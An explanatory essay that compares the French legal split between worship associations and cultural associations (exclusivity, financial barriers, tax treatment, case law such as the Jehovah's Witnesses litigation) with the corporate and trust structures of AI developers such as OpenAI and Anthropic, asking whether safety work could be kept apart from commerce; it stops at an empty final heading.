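# Purpose-restricted legal forms for AI developers: could France's split between worship and cultural associations keep safety work apart from commerce?

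## The French split and the AI companies it might be applied to

French law lets a religious group divide its activities between a worship association and a cultural association. The worship association holds services, pays the minister and looks after the building, and it may do nothing else apart from minor activities tied to worship. In exchange for this restriction, it can claim tax advantages. The cultural association runs the bookshop, the language classes and the canteen for people in need, and it keeps its own accounts.

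Companies that develop the most advanced AI systems also do two kinds of work. They sell products, and they do safety work, meaning the research, testing, monitoring and release decisions intended to prevent harm from AI systems. The two can conflict, since a test that delays a release also delays income. A company might therefore try what some mosques and Protestant congregations do in France, and place its safety work in a body whose statutes forbid everything else. Whether this could work depends on what the French rules require and how much of them could be applied to firms like OpenAI and Anthropic.

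### The three French regimes

The law of 1 July 1901 is the general French law on associations. A group forms an association by filing a declaration at the prefecture, the office of the state's representative in each department. *Le statut d'association cultuelle et les sectes* (Leclerc, 2005) describes the form as very easy to obtain, with few duties, wide legal powers and some tax relief, because the authorities presume that it does not seek profit. It may also receive public grants. Religious groups of many kinds use it for work related to worship. In *Question écrite n° 6299*, addressed to the interior minister, the deputy Pierre Morel-A-L'Huissier noted that several faiths had set up 1901 associations to handle communication, training and legal support. A religious group's association for teaching, culture, charity or trade is usually called a cultural association (*association culturelle*),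 which differs by one letter from the French term for a worship association (*association cultuelle*).

That second form dates from the law of 9 December 1905, which requires a worship association to have the practice of a religion as its exclusive object. FORIF's *Guide pratique relatif à l'application de la loi CRPR* (2023), which a forum of French Muslim representatives wrote with support from the Interior Ministry, describes it as an ordinary 1901 association with extra duties. It needs at least seven adult members, an annual general meeting and standardised accounts. Since a 2021 reform, an association that wants the form's advantages must also declare its status to the prefect every five years, and the prefect has two months to object. The association can then receive gifts and bequests free of transfer duty, its donors get tax relief, and its places of worship are exempt from property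 tax. It cannot receive public grants, apart from narrow exceptions such as those for repairs to its buildings. Protestants have the most worship associations, and Jewish congregations adopted the form from the start. The Catholic Church uses a variant, the diocesan association, which the local bishop chairs.

Parliament meant the 1905 rules to govern every association for worship, but the Catholic Church, the majority religion, at first refused to adopt the 1905 form. The law of 2 January 1907 therefore allowed public worship through ordinary 1901 associations as well, according to the Protestant federation FPF's *Diversité des régimes d'exercice du culte* (2023). Such an association may be mixed, meaning that it holds services and also does other things. Préfecture d'Ille-et-Vilaine's *La mise en conformité des statuts association dite « mixte » loi 1907* gives humanitarian, educational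 and sporting activities as examples. Grande Mosquée de Paris' *Les associations* states that the combination is lawful, but since 2021 a mixed association has had to account for worship separately and run its worship money through a dedicated bank account. It can obtain public grants for its other activities, but it does not get the tax relief for gifts to worship or the property tax exemption. Muslim and Buddhist groups mainly use this form, and many Orthodox groups have chosen it too.

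So the split is optional. A group that wants to keep prayer, sport and Arabic lessons in one body may do so, but it forgoes some money. In 2021 the government tried to move more groups to the 1905 form by giving mixed associations most of the accounting duties of worship associations without the matching tax advantages. The Sénat's *Rapport d'information sur l'application de la loi du 24 août 2021* (2024) found that they had not moved. Just over 3,000 worship associations had secured recognition or had an application pending, about 300 of them Muslim, against some 5,000 worship associations before the reform. The senators partly blamed unprepared prefectures, which treated similar files differently and sometimes demanded documents that the law does not require, so the figures do not isolate the effect of exclusivity. But the official summary *Le régime de séparation entre l'État laïque et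 les cultes* (2022) lists exclusivity, along with transparency duties and controls, among the reasons newer religions in France avoided the 1905 form. Organisations accept exclusivity when they get enough in return. An AI developer would also need something in return, and it is not obvious who would provide it.

### Two likely misreadings

The trading association paired with a French worship association is usually another nonprofit rather than a company. FORIF's guide sets out the choice for a mosque that now does everything through one mixed association: it can split into a worship association under the 1905 law and a plain 1901 association for cultural, humanitarian or other work. The 1901 association may well sell things. The guide classes the commercial sale of books, even books of doctrine, as an activity that a worship association cannot carry on, so a shop has to belong to the 1901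 association. That association cannot distribute the shop's profit, because acting without a profit motive, as the guide explains in a note on pilgrimages, means that an association may not distribute its gains.

The cultural association has no investors or share price, so it has little reason to pressure the worship association. An AI company's commercial side has investors and very large sums at stake. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit kept a 26% stake in the business, worth about $130 billion. French experience shows that two nonprofits with different purposes can coexist, but it offers much less evidence about whether a nonprofit can coexist with a company whose shareholders expect a return.

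The French rules grew out of the separation of church and state, so it is also a misreading to see them as a device for keeping money out of religion. From 1802 the French state recognised four religions (Catholic, Reformed, Lutheran and Jewish), paid their ministers and took part in choosing them. The 1905 law ended this. Its article 2 provides that the Republic neither recognises, pays nor subsidises any religion. The Conseil d'État (2004), France's highest administrative court, says the law set the legal terms of relations between the state and religions.

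According to Leclerc, the worship association was invented because this break did away with the public bodies that had managed the churches and synagogues, and somebody had to hold the property. The text of the law, in Légifrance's *La séparation des Eglises et de l'Etat* (2019), passes the property to new associations formed to carry on worship in the same districts, but returns to the state much of what had originally come from it. Protestants and Jews accepted this arrangement and became owners of their buildings. Pope Pius X forbade French Catholics to form such associations in 1906, because the law took no account of the Church's hierarchy and an association of worshippers might escape its bishop's control. The 1907 law, reproduced by AAEF (2018), then let the state and local authorities permanently take back the bishops' residences, presbyteries and seminaries that they owned and that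 no association had claimed. France and the Holy See settled the dispute only in 1923 and 1924, when they agreed on diocesan associations under the bishop's authority. Alsace and Moselle still have the older system of recognised religions.

*L'évaluation de la loi confortant le respect des principes de la République* (Lachaud and Miller, 2025), a briefing for the National Assembly, traces the 2021 reform to President Macron's campaign against "separatism". The reform's tighter rules on recognition and foreign funding follow from that campaign. The main worry in either 1905 or 2021 was not that commercial activity, such as running a bookshop, might corrupt worship. For an AI company, the danger would be that commerce might corrupt safety work, and the French legislature never designed the separation to withstand that kind of pressure. It might do so anyway, but the long life of the 1905 law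 is weak evidence that it would.

### Nonprofits, benefit corporations, trusts and votes

A nonprofit may charge for its services and run a surplus, but it has no owners to pay it to, so the money stays with the organisation and its purpose. This is true of both French associations and the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI, though French and American law differ in detail.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, may pay its shareholders, but its directors have different duties from those of an ordinary company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the ordinary rule with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that directors who distrusted him as an owner would still have breached their duties by refusing. Directors of a PBC have more discretion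 because they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the company names in its charter. This is looser than a requirement to pursue one purpose exclusively, since a PBC may enter any lawful business as long as its directors weigh all three.

In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it for someone else's benefit. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it holds a special class of shares in Anthropic itself.

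Those shares matter because shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. One share commonly carries one vote, but a charter can create classes of shares with extra votes, no votes, or votes for certain seats only. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the company's board in early October 2026, before its planned sale of shares to the public. Common shareholders filled two of the seven seats, holders of voting preferred shares filled one, and the other four belonged to the trust, which had left one vacant.

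OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. It appoints every director of the business, a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the general power to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before offering shares to the public.

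Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is organized like the French pair of associations. OpenAI has two bodies, but by its own account they share one mission, whereas worship and cultural associations are separate because their purposes differ. Anthropic looks more like a mixed association, with everything in one entity. But French law requires a mixed association to keep separate accounts for worship, while the PBC form does not require separate accounts for safety.

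### What would have to carry over

The French arrangement depends on four features, each of which would be somewhat hard to apply to an AI company. The most basic is exclusive purpose, a rule that a body may pursue only one stated purpose, apart from minor connected activities. The rule requires someone to decide which activities serve that purpose. FORIF does this for mosques almost item by item. Upkeep of the building and religious weddings count as worship, the meal that breaks the fast can be tolerated as an accessory activity, and food rounds for the poor fall outside. French courts have their own test for hard cases. An AI laboratory's activities would be harder to sort, because the same work often serves both safety and commerce. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests prevents harm and also makes the model easier to sell to a bank.

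Financial separation means separate accounts and assets, with rules on what may pass between the two bodies. The French rules are so strict that a government report on the Vie publique website calls in one heading for an end to the financial seal between worship associations and plain 1901 associations. A congregation can manage under these rules because worshippers give money directly for worship. A safety body has no comparable source of income, so its funds, computing power and access to the models would most likely come from the business it was supposed to be separate from.

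The French split requires little separation of control. The same people may belong to both associations and even sit on both boards, although FORIF recommends giving the posts to different people, especially the treasurer's, and insists that the two hold separate general meetings. The law therefore separates purposes and money but not people. This probably does little harm in a mosque, whose members want both the prayers and the Arabic lessons. In a company whose directors answer to investors on one side, the same overlap could undo the separation. Pius X also objected to the 1905 law over control, but he feared that the Church hierarchy would have too little of it.

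The two forms also differ in outside enforcement. A French worship association must go back to the prefect every five years to keep its legal advantages, and the prefect can withdraw them if the association stops following the rules. The PBC form requires no such regular review by the state. OpenAI has come closest to one, in the nearly year-long talks it held with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before completing its 2025 reorganisation.

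## What "exclusively for worship" means in French law

Article 19 of the 1905 law, as Parliament reworded it in 2021, makes the exercise of a religion the exclusive object of worship associations. It also forbids them to harm public order, whether through the object written in their statutes or through their activities. The rest of the article covers membership, yearly approval of the accounts and the bodies that must vote on important decisions. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Régime des associations exerçant des activités cultuelles* (2022), a file of laws and rulings that the constitutional court's staff compiled for a case, reproduces the article and the main decisions on it.

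The exclusivity requirement dates from 1905. The sentence on public order was added recently, but judges had already applied that condition for decades. According to Leclerc, the legislature wanted the new associations to have no aim other than worship because they were to take over existing religious property. It also feared that they would engage in politics behind a respectable front, and the same law bans political meetings in places of worship. Article 19 defines neither worship nor "exclusively", so the Conseil d'État had to define both.

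### The 1997 opinion

In the 1990s an association of Jehovah's Witnesses in Riom claimed the property tax exemption for places of worship, which the tax authority disputed. The administrative tribunal in Clermont-Ferrand suspended the case and asked the Conseil d'État what the law required. The Conseil d'État's opinion of 24 October 1997 left the Riom case to the tribunal but set out general conditions that officials still use. FORIF repeats them almost word for word in its advice to mosques.

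To qualify as a worship association, an association must hold worship, which the Conseil d'État defined as the celebration of ceremonies in which people who share a religious belief perform certain rites or practices. Worship must also be the association's only object. The association may still do the practical work that services depend on, such as buying, renting, building and maintaining the premises, and supporting and training ministers and others who help with worship. If it does anything else, it normally loses the status, unless the extra activity is directly connected with worship and strictly accessory to it. The association's activities must also not threaten public order.

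An accessory activity must therefore be both closely tied to worship and small. Publishing religious books is clearly linked to the faith, but it fails this test once it becomes a large part of what the association does. Distributing food to the poor fails at any scale, because it has no direct link with worship services.

Leclerc reads the opinion a little differently, giving the upkeep of buildings and the training of ministers as examples of accessory activities. This reading would have odd results, because a congregation building its first church may spend most of its money on construction for several years, and nobody could call that strictly accessory. In the opinion itself, the Conseil d'État classed such work as worship, with no limit on its size.

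### Statutes and conduct

Judges examine both an association's statutes and its activities, and it can fail the test on either. The Armenian Apostolic Church's association in Paris failed on its statutes, which it had amended in 1984 to include promoting the spiritual, educational, social and cultural life of the Armenian community. A painter's widow left the association pictures and other property, and a prefect allowed it to accept them. Relying only on the wording of the statutes, the Conseil d'État upheld the cancellation of that permission in 1990.

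In 1983 the Conseil d'État held that the Fraternité des serviteurs du monde nouveau could not receive a legacy because, since its foundation, it had devoted itself to publishing and distributing works of doctrine. The group had taken the form of a worship association, and the Conseil d'État was willing to assume that it also practised a religion. Good drafting is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the status. Prefects look for evidence of what the association does, and FORIF suggests sending them minutes of meetings, an activity report or the association's website.

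Officials apply much the same test to ordinary associations formed under the 1901 law. Under a 2021 decree in the Conseil constitutionnel's file, a prefect can require such an association to write worship into its statutes if its worship is more than strictly accessory or more than occasional. A cultural association can presumably host an occasional prayer without becoming a mixed association.

### How the Jehovah's Witnesses won the status

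The Jehovah's Witnesses tested this law for nearly twenty years. According to Leclerc, the movement already had one association in France when it created a second, in the form of a worship association, in 1979. It planned to merge the two, with the older association giving its property to the new one. In April 1982 the government refused to allow the gift because worship was not the new association's only activity. The association also published at least two magazines twice a month, with print runs of 100,000 each, as well as books and tracts.

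The movement responded by removing every reference to publishing from the worship association's statutes and giving the printing to the older body, which was now an ordinary 1901 association. This is the French split in its clearest form, because it separated a large publishing business from the ceremonies.

This separation did not help the Witnesses at first. In 1985 the Conseil d'État upheld the state's refusal to let their worship association accept a sympathiser's legacy. The court held that the association's activities, taken as a whole, did not make it a worship association, because of the object or nature of some of them. It did not say which ones. Leclerc argues by elimination that the judges had in mind the Witnesses' refusal of military service and blood transfusions, since the movement plainly held worship and had already moved its publishing elsewhere. That reading is plausible,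 but the judgment is very short and does not confirm it.

The court then changed course in stages. In a 1993 housing tax case, it accepted that Jehovah's Witnesses practise worship. After the 1997 opinion, the Clermont-Ferrand tribunal ruled against the Riom association, but the appeal court in Lyon reversed that ruling and also found for a sister association in Clamecy. The finance minister appealed again, arguing that subscribing to the Witnesses' doctrine on transfusions was enough to make an association a threat to public order.

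On 23 June 2000 the Conseil d'État rejected the argument because the Lyon judges had found that the authorities had neither prosecuted nor dissolved the Clamecy association, and that it had not incited its members to commit offences such as failing to help a person in danger. Leclerc explains that judges now assess an association's actions, not its doctrine, and do not count a member's private refusal of a transfusion against it. An association that actively urged people to break the law could still lose the status.

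The exclusivity rule itself caused few of these difficulties. The Witnesses met it by moving their printing works, and most of the later litigation concerned public order, where officials had more room to act on their dislike of a group. Leclerc sees a weakness in how easily sects get round the condition by dividing their activities between two associations, but the law permits this division.

Legally separate associations can still be judged together. In 2004 the Conseil d'État let a prefect refuse worship-association status to the Vajra triomphant, an association devoted to a new religion called Aumism, because of what two other associations had done. Courts had convicted those two of serious and deliberate breaches of planning law. All three worked closely together and had leaders and statutory references in common, and the judges treated them as inseparable. The founder was also facing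 criminal proceedings. The ruling concerned public order, and nothing in it suggests that a law-abiding cultural association's bookshop would count against its worship association.

### Bookshops, schools, charity, meals and flats

The law is clearest on publishing, because of the 1982 refusal and the 1983 judgment. According to Leclerc, a parish newsletter does not endanger the status, but an association that also publishes and sells brochures cannot have it, whatever its statutes say. FORIF bases its exclusion of bookshops on the 1983 judgment, but that goes somewhat further than the case, which concerned a group devoted to publishing, not a congregation with a table of books by the door. Article 19-2, which lists the income a worship association may receive, lets it charge for objects used in services. A congregation could therefore probably sell candles or hymn books for use at its own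 services, but this is an inference, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

The best authority on schools is the Commission de réflexion juridique sur les relations des cultes avec les pouvoirs publics, which the interior minister set up and the law professor Jean-Pierre Machelon chaired. Its 2006 report took the Armenian judgment to mean that a worship association may not run commercial, political, educational or even charitable activities. A school that teaches mathematics and history would therefore have to belong to another body. FORIF accepts religious instruction and Arabic taught for religious purposes as accessory activities, but not ordinary Arabic lessons, so whether a worship association may teach a language can depend on why the pupils are learning it.

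Worship in French law is much narrower than religion, and it excludes charity for the poor even where the religion commands it. FORIF classes the collection and distribution of zakat, the alms that Muslims owe, as outside worship. However, it says a worship association may tell its members about a charity and invite them to give to it directly. The Machelon commission found support for the exclusion in the 1905 law, because a 1908 amendment mentions charitable uses of property among those unrelated to worship.

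No decided case appears to deal with a paid meal after a service. The nearest guidance is a note by FORIF, which describes the meal that breaks the Ramadan fast as part of the rite when the congregation holds it for its own members. Lunch after an ordinary service has a weaker link with the rite. An occasional lunch for worshippers might still count as worship, but a restaurant open to the public every day surely would not. Charging for the lunch may be a bigger obstacle than serving it, because Article 19-2 allows charges for ceremonies, seats and objects used in worship but does not mention meals. It would be safer for the cultural association to sell the lunch, or for the worship association to serve it free and pay for it out of donations. These conclusions are all inferences from the guidance and the statute.

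An association can be taxed on a flat it owns without losing its status. The Clamecy Witnesses owned a flat and a garage, and the tax office had charged them 4,388 francs in property tax for 1995 on all their premises. The Lyon court made them pay 2,475 francs for the flat and garage, and the rest of the premises stayed exempt. The minister did not dispute that the association's statutes and its activity in those other rooms were exclusively religious. The judgment does not record whether anyone rented the flat.

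### The cap on rental income

Since 2021 the law has allowed worship associations to earn rent, up to a fixed share of their income. Before the reform, as FORIF explains, they could not own property simply to let it. They may now keep any building they acquire free of charge, such as a block of flats left to them in a member's will. The Fédération protestante de France (2023) stresses that this covers only buildings received without payment, so an association cannot use its collections to buy flats as an investment.

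An association's yearly income from buildings that are not strictly necessary to its purpose is capped at 50 per cent of its total annual resources. Article 19-2 exempts money from selling a building and income from a building that carries religious obligations, such as a duty to say masses for the donor.

Because the rent is itself part of total resources, the cap is looser than it may sound. If R is the capped rent and D is all other income, the rule is

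R / (R + D) ≤ 1/2, which means R ≤ D.

An association that receives €80,000 in gifts and fees can therefore collect up to €80,000 in rent. If gifts and fees fall to €60,000 while the rent stays the same, rent becomes 57 per cent of the total and the association exceeds the limit, although it has done nothing new with its property. Whether an organisation meets a limit of this kind depends on income from its main activity as well as from its side activity.

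A judge would be unlikely to describe half of an association's income as strictly accessory. Parliament could set a generous cap on this source of income because another rule restricts how the money is used. The rent can pay only for worship and, FORIF adds, for the upkeep of the rented buildings. An accountant can check the cap without having to define worship. But an association whose leaders spend most of their week dealing with tenants could stay well under 50 per cent. The cap also covers only income from buildings, although the Machelon commission noted in 2006 that worship associations could already hold portfolios of securities.

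### Why worship can be delimited

French officials have applied the exclusivity rule for more than a century without a statutory definition of religion. They can do so largely because worship is visible. Boyer (2005), in *Comment l'État laïque connaît-il les religions ?*, quotes the adviser to the Conseil d'État in the Riom case, who looked for a belief or faith in a divinity and a community that meets to practise it in ceremonies. Anyone can attend the ceremonies, even though the belief itself can't be seen. In examining the Jehovah's Witnesses a few years earlier, the same adviser had noted that they met regularly to pray and performed baptisms and marriages according to a set rite, all of which a tax inspector could have checked without knowing any theology.

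Worship is also easier to verify because it is repeated. A congregation worships every week, at known times and in a known building, so a prefect who doubts its account can look again, and faking the services for long would be tedious.

The state also does not need to judge whether an association worships well. According to Boyer, the 1905 law leaves the state unqualified to say which religion is true or good. A poorly attended service with a dull sermon is as much worship as high mass in a cathedral. The Machelon commission thought this restraint essential and advised the state to keep to the outward, ritual side of religion, because the law gives a status to worship but not to religion as such. If officials had to decide which activities were truly religious, they would be ruling on the content of a faith.

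The "exclusively for worship" test works because an association meets it by holding services, regardless of what the services achieve. An AI company's safety work has no obvious equivalent of the weekly service, and people usually care a great deal whether it succeeds.

### Objections

Even for worship, someone has to decide what counts. Boyer imagines a group of leek worshippers registering as a worship association. The prefecture must record their declaration, but in Boyer's view it need not grant them the advantages, because their religion lacks the age and universality that courts have looked for. Boyer concedes that such criteria favour existing religions. They are also hard to reconcile with the 1997 opinion, which mentions neither age nor universality. Leclerc follows the jurist Jean Carbonnier, who rejected novelty, small numbers and eccentric doctrine as ways to tell a sect from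 a religion. Under the opinion's wording, leek worshippers who shared a sincere belief and met for regular rites would have a fair case.

A legal definition of worship can be easy to apply but hard to defend to the groups it excludes, as a French case about atheists shows. In 1988 the Conseil d'État held that the Union des athées, whose statutes described it as a grouping of people who consider God a myth, did not practise worship and so could not receive a legacy as a worship association. Its president had argued that atheism has its own heroes, martyrs and festivals. The European Commission of Human Rights later found no objective and reasonable justification for letting worship associations inherit when the atheists could not, but the European Court never ruled on the merits.

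The definition also suits some religions better than others. A mosque is a centre of social life as well as a place of prayer, and the Machelon commission observed that the division the law assumes between worship and culture does not exist in Islam. It estimated that worship associations ran fewer than 10 per cent of mosques in 2006. The poor fit only partly explains this, since many groups did not know what they were giving up by not using this form. Other religions had difficulties too. A worship association could not pay for a television production company, even though some believers could take part in a service only through broadcasts.

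Judges interpret "worship" narrowly in Article 19, to mean rites, but in Article 2, which forbids public subsidies, they interpret it broadly to cover religious activity in general. An activity near the boundary, such as a religious magazine, could therefore be too far from the rites to belong in a worship association and too religious to receive a public grant.

Almost all the religious leaders who spoke to the commission wanted looser rules, and it considered two ways to widen the object. The first was to replace "exclusively" with "principally", which would have given associations more freedom without changing the definition of worship. The commission feared that nobody would know when an association stopped being mainly religious, although its tax position and that of its donors would depend on this. The second was to write a weaker form of the accessory test into the law, without the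 word "strictly" or the need for a direct link, so that associations could pursue activities complementary to worship. The commission called this attractive but rejected it too, because associations and officials might disagree about what was accessory.

It added that religious groups might not want their charities inside a worship association anyway, since the charities would then lose access to public grants. It preferred to leave the permitted purpose of worship associations narrow and make it easier to move money between associations.

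The commission's argument depends on "exclusively" being clearer than the alternatives. It is clearer only up to a point, because the accessory exception already requires someone to decide how much other activity is too much. Still, a strict rule with a small exception limits disputes to a few activities, such as the meal or the Arabic class, while under "principally" an association and the tax office could argue about its whole budget. There was at least one precedent for a wider reading. In 2001 the Vatican's embassy told the French foreign ministry that it regarded missionary work outside the diocese as part of a diocesan association's object, and the ministry replied that the government would not contest this, although the case law did not treat such work as worship. The Catholic Church thus used a diplomatic letter to obtain some flexibility that a small congregation could not have negotiated.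 When Parliament rewrote Article 19 in 2021, it kept "exclusively".

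## What may pass between the two associations

A congregation that divides its activities between a worship association and a cultural association also has to keep their money apart. Separate accounts and assets are not enough, because without limits on transfers the associations could still freely give each other money and assets.

Financial separation is different from separate legal personality, separate management and separate premises. A subsidiary has its own legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, but its parent company can still collect its profits every year. A French pair of associations must have separate legal personality and separate finances, but the same people can run both, and both can work in the same building.

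### Gifts, legacies and grants

Article 19-2 of the 1905 law lets a worship association receive members' contributions, collections for worship, gifts and legacies, as well as fees and rent. According to FORIF, an individual who gives to a worship association can take 66 per cent of the gift off their income tax. The state therefore forgoes €66 in tax on a gift of €100, which gives it a reason to care where the money goes afterwards.

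A cultural association can also receive gifts, and some have similar advantages. FORIF explains that an ordinary association can accept legacies if it is at least three years old and its general-interest work is charitable, educational, cultural or of a similar kind. Its donors may also get tax relief if the association has disinterested management, does non-commercial work and serves more than a small circle of people, according to the Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Gestion et construction des lieux de culte* (2016), a guide for groups that build or run places of worship. A food charity could meet these conditions, but an association that mainly sells books probably could not, and it would risk a fine if it issued tax receipts anyway.

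A congregation may take up a collection for its food charity during a service. FORIF advises that this money must not pass through the worship association's accounts, so somebody has to pay it straight into the other association's account. Cash is easy to keep separate by using two baskets, but the Machelon commission found in 2006 that donors tended to write one cheque for everything, and that small communities found it hard or impossible to ask for a separate cheque for each cause.

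Public grants follow the opposite pattern, since with narrow exceptions only the cultural association can receive them. In a 2011 case about Lyon's grant for a lift at the basilica of Fourvière, the Conseil d'État set out when a city may fund such a project. The project must serve a local public interest, such as tourism, and must not be intended for worship. The city must also ensure, for instance by contract, that the money pays only for the project and does not go to a worship association. Worshippers may use the lift like anyone else. *Le régime juridique du financement et de la fiscalité des religions* describes the ban on subsidies as fairly flexible in practice, and the Lyon case supports that view.

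### Transfers between the two bodies

A worship association may give its surplus, free of duty, to other associations formed for the same purpose. Otherwise it must put the surplus into a reserve for the costs of worship. It may not give the surplus to a cultural association.

The Ministère de l'Intérieur allowed one narrow exception in 2016. A worship association could pay for a strictly religious project run by a 1901 association, such as a chaplaincy or a joint celebration, if worship was part of that association's own purpose. FORIF's later guide states without exception that a worship association cannot fund a mixed association. A cautious treasurer would follow the stricter rule, because a worship association that breaches it could lose its status. Under the Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2022-1004 QPC of 22 July 2022* (2022), an association that loses its status does not have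 to repay the benefits it received before the loss.

Money can move more easily from a cultural association to a worship association. In principle a worship association should not receive a cultural association's surplus either, but the ministry's guide accepts such payments if the cultural association's purpose allows them. It advises both sides to check their statutes and real activities, the nature of the project, the amount, and how the payment will appear in the accounts. Article 19-2 mentions surpluses only from associations with the same purpose, so a payment from a cultural association would presumably have to count as a gift. It could not include public grant money, which may not support worship.

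The barrier therefore restricts money leaving the worship association much more than money entering it. This makes sense if the aim is to protect gifts that carry a tax advantage. But an AI developer's safety body would depend on payments from the business, which French law would allow but not require. A cultural association can stop paying its worship association at any time, and a safety body in the same position could lose its budget when the business has a bad year.

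Parliament left this barrier in place in 2021. The Machelon commission had already criticised the phrase about associations formed for the same purpose in its 2006 report. Apart from the cap on rental income, most of the 2021 financial changes concerned disclosure. Every worship association must now draw up annual accounts, whether it has €5,000 or €1 million, as Associathèque's *Associations cultuelles* (2021) explains. Both worship and mixed associations must list money from abroad separately and declare it to the state above €15,300.

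### Shared buildings and staff

Two associations in one building can each pay for the space they use. Rent pays for something the association receives, so it should not count as a transfer of surplus. But if the worship association also paid for the bookshop's floor space, it would be funding the bookshop, which the spending rule does not allow because it limits a worship association to the needs of worship and the upkeep of buildings it lets.

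Some groups own their building through a property company (*société civile immobilière*) in which both associations hold shares. The Ministère de l'Intérieur says that the worship association's shareholding must match the part of the building used for worship. It also warns that the association could lose its status if the arrangement is poorly designed. The partners need to settle who will hold the majority and how one of them can leave.

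The Grande Mosquée de Paris strongly advises against letting the cultural association work in premises that belong to the worship association, arguing that a worship association that hosts other activities no longer devotes itself exclusively to worship. This advice is cautious but sensible for rooms inside a mosque. Since 2021, however, a worship association may rent out a separate building it received in a will, within the 50 per cent cap, and there seems to be no reason why the tenant could not be its own cultural association, paying a normal rent.

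Tax officials can assess a building for property tax room by room. A New Apostolic congregation in Colmar used three basement rooms of its church for catechism, Sunday school and choir practice. The part of the building used for services was exempt, but in 2008 the Conseil d'État refused to exempt these rooms because no services took place in them and the services did not depend on them. A worship association may give religious lessons as an accessory activity, so a room can serve a permitted activity and still be taxable.

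Under the ministry's list of permitted spending, a worship association may pay lay employees for tasks that belong to its own purpose. If a caretaker looks after the prayer hall in the morning and the bookshop in the afternoon, each association should therefore pay half the salary. Two part-time contracts would be the clearest way to arrange this, though that is an inference from the spending rule. The worship association pays the whole salary of a minister of religion. Under a 2010 circular, a minister who helps run the association may draw a normal salary for religious work without the association losing its nonprofit character.

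### One association with two sets of accounts

A mixed association avoids most of these difficulties because it is a single body, but it must account for worship separately and use a dedicated bank account for it. The government added the bank account requirement through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 1893* to clearly distinguish worship from other activities.

Under Associathèque's strict reading of the accounting rule, the association must keep two distinct sets of accounts, and labelling each expense in a single ledger as worship or culture is not enough. A linking account records what passes between the two sets. The law requires only that worship form a functional unit presented separately, so this reading goes a little beyond its wording.

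These rules reveal transfers but hardly restrict them. FORIF says that a mixed association may finance either kind of activity, so its bookshop can pay the minister and its collections can pay for the library. The main limit is that public grants must be spent on the non-religious work. Allowing such grants at all is a fairly generous reading of the law. The Machelon commission took a 1992 judgment to mean that an association holding any worship could receive no public money, whereas both later guides accept grants for its other projects.

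The mixed association is subject to closer inspection in return for this freedom. According to FORIF, an auditor must certify its accounts if its budget exceeds €100,000 a year, if it receives more than €23,000 in public grants or €50,000 from abroad, or if it issues tax receipts for gifts to its charitable work. If it raises more than €50,000 from the public for worship in a year, it must also publish an account of how it spent the money. An association that ignores a prefect's order to write worship into its statutes faces, after at least a month, a penalty of up to €100 a day.

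The union of Catholic diocesan associations and other religious bodies challenged these obligations in 2022. The Constitutional Council upheld them as a way to make the funding of worship more transparent and to protect public order. It told the government to respect freedom of association and worship when setting the detailed rules.

Keeping separate accounts within one association also does not limit liability. The Grande Mosquée de Paris points out that a penalty for faulty worship accounts falls on the whole of a mixed association, but only on the worship association when there are two. Similarly, if a company reported its safety spending separately, outsiders could see that it had cut the budget, but the separate reporting would not have prevented the cut.

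### When the cultural association trades

A nonprofit that sells things may owe the same corporation tax, value added tax (VAT) and local business tax as a business. The tax authority's bulletin, BOFiP, gives its interpretation of the law and sets out a three-step test. Officials look first at how the association is managed, then at whether it competes with businesses, and finally at how it carries out the activity.

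The first step requires disinterested management, for which the Ministère de l'Intérieur lists three conditions. The leaders must be volunteers with no personal interest in the results. The association may not distribute profits in any form. Its members may not claim a share of its assets, except to take back property they contributed. Officials still tolerate pay of up to three quarters of the minimum wage for each leader, and associations with more than €200,000 of their own resources may, under certain conditions, pay one or more leaders above that limit.

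An association that passes this step and does not compete with any business owes no business taxes. If it does compete, officials compare it with a business on four points, which the French call the four Ps:

- **Product:** whether it meets a need that the market serves badly or not at all.
- **Public:** whether it serves people who could not otherwise afford the product, such as the unemployed.
- **Price:** whether it charges clearly less than a business would.
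- **Publicity:** whether it merely informs people about its work or advertises like a shop.

The first two matter most. An association that lends textbooks to poor families for a token fee would probably not be taxed, while a shop that sells ordinary books to anyone at ordinary prices would be.

Even a commercial activity can be exempt from business taxes if it is small. BOFiP sets three conditions: management must be disinterested, non-commercial work must clearly predominate, and commercial receipts must stay below a threshold. For 2026 the threshold is €80,011 in a calendar year, according to *Note relative à l’assujettissement des associations de voile aux impôts commerciaux*, guidance from the French sailing federation (FFVoile) for its clubs. The threshold applies to receipts, not profit, so a shop can exceed it while losing money. It has followed forecast inflation since the 2015 finance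 law, according to a ministerial answer from the Assemblée nationale. It was €61,145 in 2016.

An association that crosses the threshold can either pay corporation tax on all its activities or place the trade in a separately taxed sector (BOFiP, 2018). The second option means keeping separate accounts for the trade inside the same association and paying corporation tax on that part alone. It makes no difference to VAT. If trade becomes the association's main activity, the association loses this choice and owes business taxes on everything.

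The association can also move the trade into a subsidiary company. The shop's debts then normally stay with the company, and outside investors can buy shares in the company, but not in an association. OpenAI's nonprofit took a similar step in 2019, under American law and on a very different scale. If the association instead keeps the trade as a taxed sector, the trade stays under the association's own rules, without the financial claim that investors in a subsidiary would have.

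The Ministère de l'Intérieur lets a worship association charge only for activities that are directly tied to worship and bring in insignificant amounts, so the €80,011 threshold does not help one that wants to open a shop. Tax officials who find activity beyond these limits report it to the prefecture. A cultural association with bookshop sales of €50,000 could therefore be free of business taxes, while a worship association with the same sales could lose its status.

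### An example in euros

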